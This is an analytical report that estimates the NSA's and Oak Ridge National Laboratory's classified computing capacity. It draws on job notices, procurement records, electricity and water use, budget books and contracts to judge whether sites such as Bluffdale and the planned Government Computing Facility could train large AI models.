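The laboratory was still hiring for classified computing in December 2026. ORNL's advertisement, *Senior HPC Engineer, Classified Computing* (2026), is for an engineer to lead the design and management of classified high-performance computing (HPC) systems in its Field Intelligence Operations Division. Applicants need experience with tools such as CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming graphics chips (GPUs), and with the fast network links that join many computers into one. The listed duties mention large language models and "token economics", which concerns the cost of running them.

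The advertisement looks like evidence of AI work, but some of its wording seems to have come from elsewhere, possibly from a chip maker. The engineer would "guide the architecture of the next-generation of GPUs" and develop a "compelling GPU value proposition and product proposals", which are jobs for a company that sells GPUs, and the laboratory does not sell them. The preferred skills include Windows 95 and the programming language Pascal, which suggests that nobody edited the list carefully. The basic requirements are better evidence. They show the laboratory wants someone who can run a modern GPU cluster, but such a cluster could do scientific simulation as easily as AI.

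A single vacancy also doesn't indicate a machine's scale, since a 1 MW machine and a 50 MW machine both need a lead engineer. A series of job notices over several years would be more informative. For example, if the laboratory began recruiting many operators and cooling technicians with intelligence clearances, a large new machine would be the obvious explanation.

Notices for the purchase of computers can reveal much more. BidNet Direct's *High Performance Computer*, a copy of a notice from the laboratory, describes a machine that may draw up to 4 MW. Three quarters of its nodes (the individual computers in the system) would have only ordinary processors, and the rest would also have GPUs. The laboratory also specified the temperature of the cooling water. ORNL's page for the purchase gives the end of July 2026 as the expected date of the contract award. The published specifications don't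 tie this computer to classified work. A similar notice for the Government Computing Facility would show what kind of computing the sponsor planned, so the laboratory probably won't publish one.

### Electricity use across the laboratory

The laboratory does publish its total electricity use. *FY 2024 Site Sustainability Plan* (Goins, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports 561,051 megawatt-hours for fiscal 2023, an average of 64 MW. About 68 percent went to four research facilities: a reactor, a particle accelerator, a nanoscience center and the Computational Sciences Building, which houses the public supercomputers. The remaining 32 percent averaged about 20 MW.

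If the total includes the classified computers, they must draw less than 20 MW, because that figure also covers most of the laboratory's offices, workshops and other buildings. This limit is well below the 31 MW estimated by applying the public computing center's ratios to Building 5300.

A tighter but much less secure estimate is possible. The laboratory assigns about 75 percent of its electricity to an "excluded" category for essential systems that are exempt from energy-saving targets. If the four research facilities all belong to that category, about 7 percent of the total, or 4.5 MW, is left for other exempt systems. Classified computers are an obvious candidate, but Goins and colleagues do not list what else the category contains. Both percentages are rounded, and an error of one percentage point equals 0.64 MW.

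The total may not even include the classified computers. The laboratory checks its bills against meters where utilities enter the site. If TVA meters the 2013 substation separately and bills the sponsor, that electricity could be missing from the laboratory's figures. Goins and colleagues wrote that the rules for greenhouse gas reporting allow no exclusions "regardless of mission", which suggests the electricity is included, but those rules might not cover electricity that another agency buys.

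Even a complete total of Oak Ridge's power use would not be enough to isolate a secret machine of a few megawatts, because the known loads vary too much. The number of reactor cycles varies from year to year, and the accelerator ran less in 2023 during an upgrade. The public computers' power use also fluctuates. On a day that Rogers plotted, the supercomputer Titan averaged 5.9 MW but peaked at about 9 MW. An outsider would need separate readings for every other large load to find the classified share by subtraction. The laboratory had not finished metering its buildings in 2023, and it used estimates to divide up some of the consumption.

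Figures for individual buildings are not much help either. Building 5300 is not on a list of the 25 facilities that use the most water per square foot, but neither is Building 5600, which houses the public supercomputers, so a building's absence from the list does not show that it has no large computer to cool. The laboratory probably records the water for the supercomputers' cooling towers separately.

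The Government Computing Facility would be much harder to conceal in the laboratory's total electricity use, because a constant load of 70 MW would more than double it. Goins and colleagues do not seem to have allowed for this load. They expected the four research facilities to account for nearly 77 percent of electricity by 2030, but another 70 MW elsewhere on the site would bring that share below half. Either they did not expect the new building to be running by then, or they did not expect its electricity to be counted in the laboratory's total.

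### Records that could narrow the range

Water sales might reveal a new classified load. The laboratory buys its water from the city of Oak Ridge and used 666.5 million gallons in fiscal 2023. Cooling towers running at four cycles of concentration would need about 320 to 460 million gallons a year to remove 70 to 100 MW of heat. That would raise the laboratory's water use by roughly 50 to 70 percent, unless the designers chose dry coolers.

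The public supercomputers provide a check on this method. High-performance computing used 19 percent of the laboratory's water in 2023, or about 127 million gallons. At four cycles, that is enough to remove some 28 MW of heat, which is reasonable for a center whose largest machine, Frontier, runs on 30 MW. The NSA uses almost exactly the same amount of water in a year at Bluffdale. This suggests that the two sites' cooling towers remove similar amounts of heat, though not necessarily that their computers are similar.

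Environmental records for Building 7680 could be more specific than the 2013 form. The Energy Department will have to review the project, and a building of this size may need a fuller assessment than a categorical exclusion. Large backup generators normally need an air permit, which would list their size. If the generators could carry only part of the load, their combined output would be a lower limit on the building's power supply. The laboratory may also have to change its discharge permit to cover water drained from cooling towers.

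The laboratory gets most of its power directly from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), so TVA, not the city, would be the place to ask for an electricity bill. TVA is a federal corporation and is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Record 28515 would be a good first request because the Energy Department has already confirmed that it exists, though TVA could withhold the transformer ratings on security grounds.

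## What budgets and contracts show

The NSA pays for a data center out of two budgets. The public military construction budget covers the building and its power and cooling plant. Congress approves this money project by project, so the Defense Department publishes a book each year with a form for each project, giving its cost, its purpose and sometimes its size in megawatts. The classified intelligence budget covers the computers.

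In the form for Bluffdale in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Budget Estimates* (2011), the NSA describes a data center with 65 MW of technical load, the figure the Corps of Engineers gave bidders, and puts the project's cost at $1,529.5 million. The form separately lists another $192 million for "Equipment & Utilities" from other appropriations but does not itemize it. By contrast, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Budget Estimates* (2012) itemizes $393.5 million of equipment funded from other appropriations for a missile defense site in Romania and gives the source of the money for each item.

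The $192 million was not enough to fill Bluffdale with computers. Brewster Kahle estimated that the site could hold 10,000 racks at $100,000 each. Even if none of the money went to utilities, it would have bought fewer than 2,000 racks. Most of the money for the machines, and perhaps all of it, must have been in the classified budget.

### Three prices for Bluffdale

Published figures for the site's cost range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. They differ mainly because they include different expenses, and a higher figure does not mean more computing capacity.

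The lowest cost figure for the Utah site is the price of the main construction contract. The NSA cited $1.2 billion at the groundbreaking, and Army Technology gives the same amount for the design and construction contract. HigherGov lists the exact value as $1,251,343,793. The fixed-price contract received nine bids and went to a joint venture of Balfour Beatty, DPR and Big-D.

The $1.5 billion figure is the budget for the whole construction project. The press reported it before work began, for example in Computerwoche's *NSA to build $1.5B cybersecurity center near Salt Lake City*. The budget exceeds the main contract by $278 million. About $146 million of the difference was set aside for unexpected costs and for supervising and inspecting the work. Separate contracts may explain much of the rest. The NSA ordered utilities from Utah's Military Installation Development Authority in May 2010,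 and the project budget included $105 million for water, sewer, gas and related work.

The $1.7 billion figure is harder to interpret. On the Bluffdale form, the Department of Defense adds $208.4 million of "inventory," dated September 30, 2008, to the project cost, for a total of $1,737.9 million. Inventory normally means property that already exists, but design work did not start until that November, and the only existing structure listed on the form is a communications hut due for demolition. Based on the form, the $208.4 million could be either an early payment toward the data center under an outdated heading or unrelated to the project.

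The $1.5 billion does not cover the full cost of the building, even without computers. The department lists about $60 million of design work under a separate planning account. Adding that and the $192 million for equipment and utilities brings the total to about $1.8 billion, and most or all of the computers would still be extra.

Of the $1.5 billion, electrical work inside the facility accounts for $649 million, or 42 percent, and mechanical work, which includes cooling, for another $215 million. The building shells cost only $56 million. Bluffdale was expensive because of its power supply, so its cost might seem a good basis for estimating the power capacity of other NSA buildings.

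### Fort Meade and the cost of a megawatt

The NSA's supercomputing center at its Fort Meade headquarters provides a test because the department published both its cost and its power. The 2011 budget book lists a High Performance Computing Center with 60 MW of technical load for $860.6 million. *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, a page by the builder Kiewit, has the same project number and gives an area of about 570,000 square feet, divided into several data halls and supporting space.

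Bluffdale's construction budget works out to $23.5 million per megawatt of technical load, and Fort Meade's to $14.3 million. Applying Bluffdale's rate to Fort Meade's budget would give an estimate of 37 MW instead of the actual 60 MW, and applying Fort Meade's rate to Bluffdale's budget would give 107 MW. These two projects were for the same agency and were priced on the same form in the same month, so an estimate for a building with a different owner or from a different decade could be much further off.

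Electrical work explains most of the gap. It cost about $10 million per megawatt at Bluffdale and less than $4 million at Fort Meade. Backup power may be one reason. The Bluffdale plans include a dedicated substation for each critical battery system, while the Fort Meade plans include backup generation to support "critical processes", which may mean only part of the load. Backup matters more for an archive that analysts search around the clock than for a supercomputer, which can restart a calculation after a power failure. However, Kiewit also lists extensive generators and batteries at Fort Meade, so backup is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

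The line for outside equipment is an even poorer guide. For Fort Meade, where it also covers furniture and security work, it fell from $112 million in the 2011 book to $40 million in the 2012 book, although the planned 60 MW did not change.

The center matters for any estimate of the NSA's total capacity. NPR described it as two-thirds the size of Bluffdale, but its planned technical load was more than nine tenths of Bluffdale's. Its form also specifies space to suit "state-of-the-art high-performance computing devices", the same wording as at Bluffdale. The Department of Defense expected the first module in June 2014 and the whole project in December 2015, so the 107 MW that the headquarters averaged in fiscal 2014 can include little of the center's load. At full load, its computers alone would increase that figure by more than half.

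The construction books also give power figures for smaller NSA sites. At Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado, the agency expected to run out of power capacity around fiscal 2015 and asked for a building with up to five 2.5 MW generators. At Menwith Hill, a station in northern England, it said the site needed about 35 MW of standby generation. These figures cover offices and communications equipment as well as computers, so they can't simply be added to the 125 MW of technical load at Bluffdale and Fort Meade.

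### The leaked budget of 2013

The leaked intelligence budget that The Washington Post published in August 2013 gave the NSA about $10.8 billion for that fiscal year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*, the disclosure included budgets for individual agencies and program areas within them. The NSA's total was close to CNN Money's estimate of about $10 billion from two months earlier.

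Construction is the only budget line that outsiders can match to particular sites. The leaked classified budget gave the NSA $562.0 million for construction. In the public budget for the same year, the Department of Defense requested the same total for the agency: $550.7 million for named projects, $8.3 million for planning and design, and $3.0 million for minor works. The two budgets therefore seem to cover the same construction program, with no secret buildings in the classified one.

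Nearly seven eighths of that money was for two computing centers. The one at Fort Meade was to receive $300.5 million, and the one at Bluffdale $191.4 million, its fourth and last installment. The rest was for projects in Colorado, at Fort Meade and at Menwith Hill.

The list includes nothing in Tennessee, but this is weak evidence against an NSA program at Oak Ridge. The NSA could have reimbursed the laboratory from its operating or research funds without asking for military construction money. Building 5300 was also several years old by then, so a new machine inside it would not have needed a construction project.

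The other $10.2 billion had to cover salaries, the collection of communications, research, computers and everything else the agency did. A program area can include work at many sites, so even an exact figure for code-breaking or data processing would not give the value of the machines at Bluffdale or Oak Ridge. The figures are also from 2013, and the government does not normally publish the NSA's share of intelligence spending.

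### Computers in contractors' buildings

Two contracts that became public in 2021 show that the NSA also gets computing power from equipment outside its own data centers. The journalist Bradbury reported in *HPE inks $2 billion high-performance computing deal with the NSA* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) would supply the agency with high-performance computing as a service for ten years. HPE would build the system with its own Apollo and ProLiant servers and manage it at a data center provided by QTS Realty Trust, a commercial operator. HPE expected the system to handle "complex data needs", including deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

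The system would not be on NSA premises such as Bluffdale or Fort Meade, according to Bradbury, although HPE called this an on-premises service. HPE's marketing uses that term for equipment set aside for one customer, as opposed to a shared public cloud. The service was due to start in 2022. The NSA has not disclosed how many servers the system uses or how much power they draw, so the contract's value is the only public indication of its scale.

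The second contract, code-named WildandStormy, was for up to $10 billion of cloud computing from Amazon. Microsoft challenged the award in 2021. In October of that year, GAO, which also rules on contract disputes, upheld part of the challenge and recommended that the NSA reevaluate the bids. Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported in April 2022 that the agency had again chosen Amazon.

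The NSA has not said where Amazon's equipment would be. Amazon runs separate cloud regions for classified work, so the computing is most likely in Amazon's own secure buildings. The $10 billion is the most the agency may order, and it can go to storage and software as well as processing, so dividing it by the price of a server would not show how much hardware is installed.

These contracts weaken any estimate of the NSA's computing that covers only Bluffdale and Oak Ridge. An inspector who found only disk drives at both sites could not conclude that the agency had no capacity for training AI. There may be better public evidence about a commercial data center than a military one, since its owner advertises its power supply to customers. But such a building usually has several tenants, so a record of its total load would not show how much power the NSA was using.

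Renting computing can also shift the cost of an NSA data center from the construction budget to a classified service bill. The contractor builds or leases the center and recovers the cost in its fees.

### What $200 million a year would buy

HPE's contract averages $200 million a year over ten years, less than 2 percent of the NSA's 2013 budget. (This is separate from the $200 million that the Oak Ridge laboratory estimated its planned classified building would cost to construct.) The following example shows how many AI servers one year of the contract's funding could buy.

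Large buyers negotiate prices in private, so the price here is an assumption. Suppose that in 2026 a server with eight recent Nvidia chips costs $500,000, including its share of the network, and draws 14 kilowatts. With the PUE of 1.25 at Oak Ridge's public computing center:

1. $200 million ÷ $500,000 = 400 servers, or 3,200 chips
2. 400 × 14 kilowatts = 5.6 MW of IT load
3. 5.6 MW × 1.25 = 7 MW in total

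Older chips give a similar result. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the same money would buy 6,400 chips, which would draw 6.4 MW at one kilowatt each. The newer chips do considerably more computation, so the example is a better guide to power than to computing capacity. If a server costs $350,000 instead of the assumed price, the IT load would be 8 MW, and if it costs $700,000, the load would be 4 MW.

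One year's spending would therefore fill less than a tenth of Bluffdale's 65 MW. But a buyer who spent $200 million every year and kept each server for five years would eventually have 2,000 servers and an IT load of 28 MW. The match with the 28 MW from Bluffdale's water records is a coincidence. Filling all 65 MW would take about 4,600 servers and $2.3 billion, which is far more than the building itself cost and nearly sixty times the $40 million electricity bill that the press once attributed to the site.

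HPE's contract would buy fewer servers than this because the fees also have to pay for the data center, electricity, staff and profit. If 60 percent went to hardware, the five-year total would fall to about 17 MW. The remaining uncertainty is about the type of machine. By Kahle's figures, $200 million of storage racks would have drawn about 12 MW, twice as much as the AI servers, while providing almost no capacity for training.

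A budget is a weaker limit on computing capacity than a power supply because the NSA can accumulate hardware over several years, rent what it does not buy, install machines that another intelligence agency has paid for, and move money between programs without telling the public. The agency's 2013 budget, excluding construction, was $10.2 billion, which would buy about 290 MW of AI servers at the assumed 2026 price. The NSA could never have spent all of it on servers, but the published total alone does not rule out any plausible figure for Bluffdale or Oak Ridge.

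Electricity limits the NSA's computing capacity more firmly than its budget does. However much the agency spends on servers, it cannot run more of them in a building than the power and cooling plant will support, and a larger plant takes years to build. But a power limit applies to only one site, while the budget covers the whole agency, including the computing it rents.

A large expansion of Bluffdale's power plant would probably need military construction money, which appears in the public part of the budget. In the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Data* (2025), the NSA requested $981.6 million for projects at Fort Meade and San Antonio and nothing for Utah. The request gives no sign that the NSA was planning to raise Bluffdale's 65 MW limit, though it does not rule out an expansion in another year or one that a utility paid for, recovering the cost through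 its rates.

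## What kinds of computer the sites could hold

With 65 MW for its computers, Bluffdale could run an archive, a search system, a code-breaking machine or an AI cluster. The annual electricity bill could be the same for each, but the equipment would differ in how much power each rack draws, how fast the machines exchange data, and whether they can train a neural network.

| Load | Power per rack | Network | Use for AI training |
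|---|---|---|---|
| Disk storage | about 5–6 kW | Moderate, to move files in and out | Almost none, except to hold the data |
| General servers | 7–20 kW | Moderate | Poor |
| Custom code-breaking chips | No public figure | Very little for guessing keys | None or almost none |
| AI accelerators | 40–60 kW, or 120–140 kW for the newest | Extremely fast | High |

TechSpot gives the ranges for general servers and AI racks. The storage figure follows from Brewster Kahle's estimates for Bluffdale.

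Jacobs describes the Utah Data Center as "a storage facility" for the intelligence agencies, but its design power is high for storage. Lux Ex Umbra allowed for 3,300 to 4,000 racks. The 30 MW planned for opening would give each rack 7.5 to 9 kW, about right for a mixture of disks and ordinary servers. The full 65 MW would give each 16 to 20 kW, roughly three times what Kahle's disks need. Either the NSA wanted a very large margin or it expected to install equipment that draws more power than disks.

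### Code-breaking machines and neural networks

The most detailed public description of a modern NSA code-breaking machine comes from documents that a New York University server exposed to the internet. The Intercept (2017) reported that they describe WindsorGreen, a joint project of the university, IBM and the Defense Department that was almost certainly meant for the NSA. The documents date from 2005 to 2012, and the machine could not have been ready before 2014. It uses an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip that does one task very well and little else. IBM expected the chip to perform at least twice as well as the one in the machine's predecessor, WindsorBlue, and aimed for half the power use. Meeting both goals would give at least four times the work per watt in a single generation, so even someone who knew such a machine's electricity use could badly misjudge its speed.

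Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher who reviewed the documents for The Intercept, guessed that WindsorGreen would far outperform the supercomputers on the TOP500 list at cryptography. That speed would not help train a neural network. In a brute-force attack, each chip tests its own share of the possible keys and sends back a result only if one works. The chip operates on whole numbers and single bits, uses hardly any memory, and exchanges almost no data with the other chips.

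Training a large language model has nearly the opposite requirements. The model contains hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, spread over the memory of many chips. The chips multiply large tables of decimal numbers, exchange the results and adjust the model, repeating this for weeks or months. In *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal The Next Wave, agency staff wrote that commercial developers had needed huge numbers of parallel processors with quick access to memory and storage distributed across the system. A chip designer who wants to test as many keys as possible leaves out the decimal arithmetic, the memory and the fast links to make room for testing more keys, and new software can't add them later.

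Some code-breaking is less specialized. Factoring the large numbers behind RSA, a common encryption method, includes a stage in which the machines must exchange a lot of data. Schneier, in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*, complained that The Intercept had withheld most of the documents, so experts could not tell what key length WindsorGreen could attack or how. The Intercept does not place the machine at Bluffdale or Oak Ridge either. The NSA's British counterpart considered buying a WindsorBlue in 2012, and Norway's intelligence service bought a machine based on it, so the design does not seem to need a giant site.

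GPUs, the chips behind most AI, can also be used for code-breaking. They handle whole numbers as well as decimals, and people have long used them to guess passwords. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies told the NSA they had made unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article does not specify whether that power would go into finding an attack or carrying it out. If carrying out the attack required it, the NSA would have more reason to buy AI chips for code-breaking. A hall full of GPUs would therefore prove that the agency could train AI, but not that it was doing so.

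Many of the largest scientific supercomputers now consist mainly of GPUs too, including Frontier at Oak Ridge. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes two more for the same laboratory: Lux, an AI cluster planned for early 2026, and Discovery, due in 2028. The department expects scientists to train AI models on Discovery as well as run simulations. Both machines are for unclassified work, but an agency doing classified work could order similar ones from the same manufacturers.

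A slow network could still make such a machine poorly suited to AI. In The Next Wave (2013), two researchers studied a program that simulates the compression of a beryllium shell. They recorded a run on 1,000 nodes, then calculated how long it would have taken on other networks. Links a quarter as fast would have changed the total time by a tiny fraction of a percent. The nodes exchanged only 14 terabytes in an hour and a half. A chip in a current AI rack could move that much in about eight seconds at the 1.8 terabytes per second that Supermicro lists. The researchers warned supercomputing centers against paying for network speed that their programs don't need. A center that followed this advice might have thousands of suitable chips and still be unable to train a large model efficiently.

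### Fitting AI racks into a hall at Bluffdale

When the Army Corps of Engineers wrote its specification for Bluffdale, almost all data centers used air cooling. Data Center Knowledge reported that David Prucnal, who worked on advanced computing for the Defense Department, put the upper range for air at 10 to 15 kW per rack in an article for The Next Wave. He found that tanks of mineral oil could handle 30 kW. Better building design can raise the limit for air. Intel, for example, converted a 5,000-square-foot chip factory into a data center that cools up to 43 kW per rack, nearly always with outside air. None of these methods can cool a current Nvidia rack, which needs liquid piped directly to its chips.

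One such rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has a 132 kW power supply and measures 600 by 1,068 millimeters, according to Supermicro. A single hall at Bluffdale has 25,000 square feet and a quarter of the site's 65 MW:

1. Racks: 16,250 kW ÷ 132 kW = 123, with about 8,900 chips
2. Floor under the racks: 123 × 6.9 square feet = about 850 square feet
3. Floor with aisles, at 30 square feet per rack: about 3,700 square feet, or 15 percent of the hall

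A working cluster also needs racks for networking and management. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* pairs every 16 computing racks with 10 of these, which would bring the total to 200 racks and about 6,000 square feet. Powering the extra racks would mean running a few fewer AI racks, but three quarters of the hall would still be empty. Filling the whole floor with AI racks would take about 110 MW, far more than the entire site was built to supply to its computers, so power limits how many it could hold. Disk storage would run out of floor space first, because 833 storage racks would fill the same hall and use only about 5 MW.

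The hall would have to remove about as much heat as its designers planned for, or less, but the heat would come from far fewer places. Bluffdale already has a chiller plant, so contractors could extend its pipes to the racks. They could also install heavier electrical feeds, and might have to strengthen the raised floor, since each rack weighs 3,000 pounds, according to TechRadar. With four halls, the NSA could rebuild one while the others kept running. Retrofitting is common enough that the equipment maker Vertiv mentioned it when it released a standard 7 MW design for these racks, Data Center Dynamics reported. Two installations of that size would use most of a hall's power.

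The NSA could cool the racks with liquid without adding new pipes, because Supermicro sells a unit that takes heat from the liquid in a rack and blows it into the room, with no connection to the building's water. If the NSA spread 123 racks evenly over the hall, each would have about 200 square feet, and the average heat would match the 650 watts per square foot in the original design. Keeping the air around each rack cool enough would still be difficult.

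Air-cooled AI servers would be simpler. The eight-chip server in the earlier price example draws 14 kW, which is within Prucnal's range for air cooling. Putting one in each of 833 racks would give the hall about 6,700 chips and use 11.7 MW. That is three quarters as many chips as in the liquid-cooled example, but the fastest links would connect groups of only eight chips instead of 72. The age of the halls is therefore only a minor obstacle to AI training.

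### The contrast with Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the Government Computing Facility will support "evolving HPC systems and technical refresh", which means replacing whole machines as better ones appear. The data halls will sit above a floor of mechanical and electrical equipment, so pipes and cables can come up from below. This layout suits liquid cooling, and an archive would not need it.

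The NSA's computing center at Fort Meade has about 70,000 square feet of equipment space for 60 MW, according to Timmons Group, which did civil engineering there. That is roughly 860 watts per square foot, a third more than at Bluffdale but well below Frontier's 4,100 or so. A new building for successive supercomputers would have to allow for densities closer to Frontier's.

If the laboratory builds the facility as described, it would be better suited to AI training than Bluffdale as soon as it opens. Designers who want a building to outlast several generations of machines have to plan for what manufacturers sell, and most large machines now use GPUs and liquid cooling. However, the laboratory's fact sheet does not mention AI, and a sponsor could fill the halls with custom code-breaking chips. Building 5300 is much harder to judge because neither its power supply nor its computers are public.

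### What officials have said about the NSA's AI hardware

Officials do not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 that the NSA trains, or even runs, AI models on its own hardware. They have said a good deal about using AI but very little about whose computers do the work. In August 2026 the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that access could mean using a company's service or installing a copy in a government environment, and Kosiba did not say which models the agency already used.

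Government documents leave the same gap. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 has a section on publicly available AI models "hosted in classified environments", according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, but a classified environment can belong to a contractor. An executive order of June 2026 requires the NSA to maintain a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency must run these tests somewhere, but testing a finished model takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train one, and the developer could supply that hardware.

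Unnamed officials gave more detail in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. It reported in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request, partly for facilities that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Congress still had to approve the request. The intelligence agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable buildings, and they ran their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud. The shortage had kept the NSA and CIA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified cloud networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, describes a task force that was still assessing how to install commercial models on the most secret NSA and Pentagon networks.

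These accounts make it unlikely that Bluffdale or Building 5300 held a large cluster of the newest Nvidia chips in the spring of 2026. An agency with thousands of them would probably not have struggled to run ChatGPT. The agency could still have owned older AI chips, or had a separate cluster that the officials did not know about or would not discuss. The new $9 billion could also buy more servers than Bluffdale can power. If half of it went to servers at the price assumed earlier, they would draw about 126 MW, nearly twice what the site can supply to its computers.

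### Signs visible from outside

A change in cooling is the sign outsiders are most likely to notice, since dry coolers stand outdoors and show up in satellite images. The only known example at either site is at Bluffdale, where the NSA said in 2022 that it was replacing evaporative systems with dry coolers. However, that was before ChatGPT existed and well before Nvidia sold its 132 kW racks, and saving water in a desert state is enough to explain the change.

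A refit could also reduce a site's water and electricity use, even if it added computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia aims to solve AI's water consumption problems with direct-to-chip cooling* reports the company's claim that its liquid-cooled racks are 300 times more water-efficient than existing coolers. NVIDIA also says that liquid cooling reduces the need for chillers. SemiAnalysis estimates that cooling takes 60 to 80 percent of the electricity a data center uses for overhead, so a refitted hall might use less power in total while doing far more computation. A sharp drop in Bluffdale's water use would therefore be worth investigating, but its annual total barely changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25.

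New transformers or a larger substation would indicate that a site had more power, but not what the power was for. No public record shows such an upgrade at Bluffdale, where the original plant already allowed for 65 MW. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department's 2013 form linked a planned substation to a national security computer, but 2013 was too early for the plan to be a sign of modern AI. The laboratory also expected to order high-voltage work in late 2026, which has no announced connection to a classified building.

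The pattern of the load over time would reveal much more. Disks draw nearly constant power, and search servers tend to be busiest when analysts are at work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for weeks, with sudden dips when they all pause to exchange data or save their progress. The power draw of scientific supercomputers also swings, as Titan's did at Oak Ridge, so a single day's readings might mislead. Months of readings at intervals of a second or less would probably distinguish an archive from a training cluster. Rocky Mountain Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority are the outside organizations most likely to have detailed readings, and neither has published any for these computers.

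## How much AI training the known power could support

Because AI racks would fit in the halls at Bluffdale, the practical limit on AI computing there is power. An outsider can estimate the largest training run a site could support by assuming that every watt goes to AI chips. That is probably false for both Bluffdale and Oak Ridge, but it turns a power figure into an upper limit. The estimate takes two formulas:

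number of chips = site power ÷ (PUE × server power per chip)

training size in FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the ordinary processors, memory, storage and network equipment around it. Utilization is the fraction of the chip's data-sheet speed that a real training run achieves.

### Values for current hardware

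Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) multiply a chip's rated power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, which gives 1.42 kW per H100. In its *Methodology* for estimating the capacity of large AI data centers, the research group Epoch AI instead starts from the power of a whole server and adds 14 percent for equipment outside it. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, which gives 1.45 kW per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten's simpler rule of thumb, one kilowatt per chip, gives 40 percent more chips for the same power.

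Pilz and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.10 at specialized AI data centers in 2025. Epoch AI assumes higher values, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, because its figures cover the hottest days, when cooling takes the most power. Lux Ex Umbra's figures imply a PUE for Bluffdale closer to 1.4 than to 1.2.

The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent utilization, which is within the 38 to 43 percent range that Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s.

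Newer chips draw more power each but do more work per watt. Epoch AI publishes the power and computing capacity of the largest AI campuses of 2026, from which we can calculate the power needed per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 MW for its computers and the capacity of 1,112,000 H100s, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. The figure is 0.81 kW for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and 0.83 kW for Microsoft's campus in Atlanta. A round figure of 0.8 kW is reasonable for Nvidia hardware of 2026. Amazon's own chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, are less efficient and need about 1.27 kW for the same work.

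### Three cases

The table assumes that all the listed power reaches AI servers and that the servers run at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. The last column gives the largest training run that 2026 hardware could complete in nine months. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods.

| Site and power | H100s | Days to 10^26 FLOP | H100-equivalents with 2026 hardware | Days to 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in nine months |
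|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffdale, load inferred from water: 30 MW | 21,000 | 137 | 37,500 | 78 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Bluffdale, design: 65 MW | 46,000 | 63 | 81,000 | 36 | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| Government Computing Facility, planned: 70–100 MW | 50,000–71,000 | 41–59 | 87,500–125,000 | 23–33 | 8.2 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 |

For 30 MW and H100s, the steps are:

1. 30,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 21,400 chips
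2. 21,400 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 = 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s
3. 10^26 ÷ (8.5 × 10^18) = 11.8 million seconds, or about four and a half months

This calculation leaves out two corrections. First, the 30 MW covers the whole site, including cooling. With a PUE of 1.4, the computers would get about 21 MW, enough for 15,300 H100s, and the run would take a little over six months. Second, the water figure is an average over a year, and machines are sometimes idle or under repair. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. If Bluffdale averaged 70 percent, it would have about 21,900 chips installed. The two corrections nearly cancel, so 21,000 is a fair estimate of how many H100s could have produced the observed load.

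The 65 MW figure already excludes cooling, so it needs no PUE correction. Using the 54 MW that the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute lists for the site would lower the number of H100s to about 39,000 and lengthen the run to 76 days, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

If the Government Computing Facility's 70 to 100 MW includes cooling, and the building has a PUE of 1.25, 2026 hardware would need 29 to 42 days for 10^26 FLOP instead of 23 to 33. However, the building would probably hold later chips, because the Oak Ridge laboratory did not expect to award the construction contract until 2027. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year. Three more years at that rate would multiply the facility's capacity by 2.4.

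The table omits Building 5300 because there is no public figure for its power. But a 10^26 FLOP training run does not need a very large building. Spread over nine months, it takes about 10,700 H100s and 15 MW, or 8.5 MW with 2026 hardware. Some rough estimates of Building 5300's power are in that range.

### A test on Frontier

Frontier, the public supercomputer at Oak Ridge, provides a check on the method because its power, speed and chips are all known. *Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, a page by Frontier's manufacturer, HPE, lists a speed of 1.353 exaflops in the TOP500 test and an efficiency of 54.98 gigaflops per watt. Dividing speed by efficiency gives about 24.6 MW, somewhat below the 30 MW the laboratory quotes.

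Frontier was built with 37,632 AMD MI250X chips, each rated at about 500 watts. With the multiplier of 2.03, each chip should account for about 1 kW. An estimate based only on the machine's power draw of 24.6 MW would therefore give about 24,000 chips, a third too few. Starting from 30 MW would give nearly 30,000, still a fifth too few.

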